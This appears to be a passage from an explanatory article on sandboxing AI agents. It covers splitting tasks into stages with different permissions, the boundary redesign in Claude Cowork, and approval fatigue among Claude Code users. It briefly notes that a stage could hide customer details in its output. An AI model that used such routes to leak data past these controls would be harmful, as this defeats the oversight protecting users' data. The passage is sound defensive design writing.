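Restrictions can also prevent a program from doing its job. Anthropic accepts this in its chat product, where Claude runs code in a temporary container with no access to the user's files. This limits both the damage the code can do and the tasks it can perform.

A team can often keep a program useful by splitting it into stages with different permissions. Narasimha cites the view that serious harm usually requires a session to combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data and a way to communicate with the outside or change something. Removing any one of these greatly limits the damage. Sandlock lets a user split a task this way and pass data between the stages. For example, one stage of a sales report could read customer records without a network connection and produce monthly totals, and a second could upload the totals without access to the records. The first stage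 could still hide a customer's details among the totals, so the team should check that its output contains only the expected numbers.

Sometimes the sandbox boundary is in the wrong place. The first version of Claude Cowork ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine, so the product was unusable whenever the machine failed to start. Anthropic moved the agent outside and left only the code that the agent executed in the virtual machine. Claude could then help the user fix the fault, and the virtual machine still limited which files and addresses the code could reach.

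### Approval fatigue

Many systems ask a person to approve each risky action, but Anthropic found that people paid less attention the more requests they saw. Users of Claude Code approved about 93% of requests, though this alone doesn't prove carelessness, since most requests were probably harmless. Anthropic also found that experienced users let the agent proceed automatically about twice as often as new ones. Experienced users also interrupted it more often while it worked, which may be a better use of their attention if they can follow what it is doing.

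A fixed boundary removes most approval requests. With the operating-system sandbox, someone who used to see 100 requests a day would see about 16. The rest should concern actions that the sandbox can't contain or undo, such as connecting to a new network destination, making a payment or permanently deleting data. Each request should also describe what will change, because "Delete 4,200 customer records" is easier to judge than the command that would do it, particularly for someone who can't read commands.
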